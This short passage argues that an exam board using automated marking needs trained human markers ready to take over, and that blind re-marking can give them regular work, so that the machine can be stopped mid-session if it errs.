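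An exam board can realistically suspend automated marking only if trained people are ready to take over. If it has dismissed its markers, it can't stop using the machine in the middle of a session, however large the error. It therefore needs to keep paying enough people to mark regularly, and the blind re-marking can give them some of that work.
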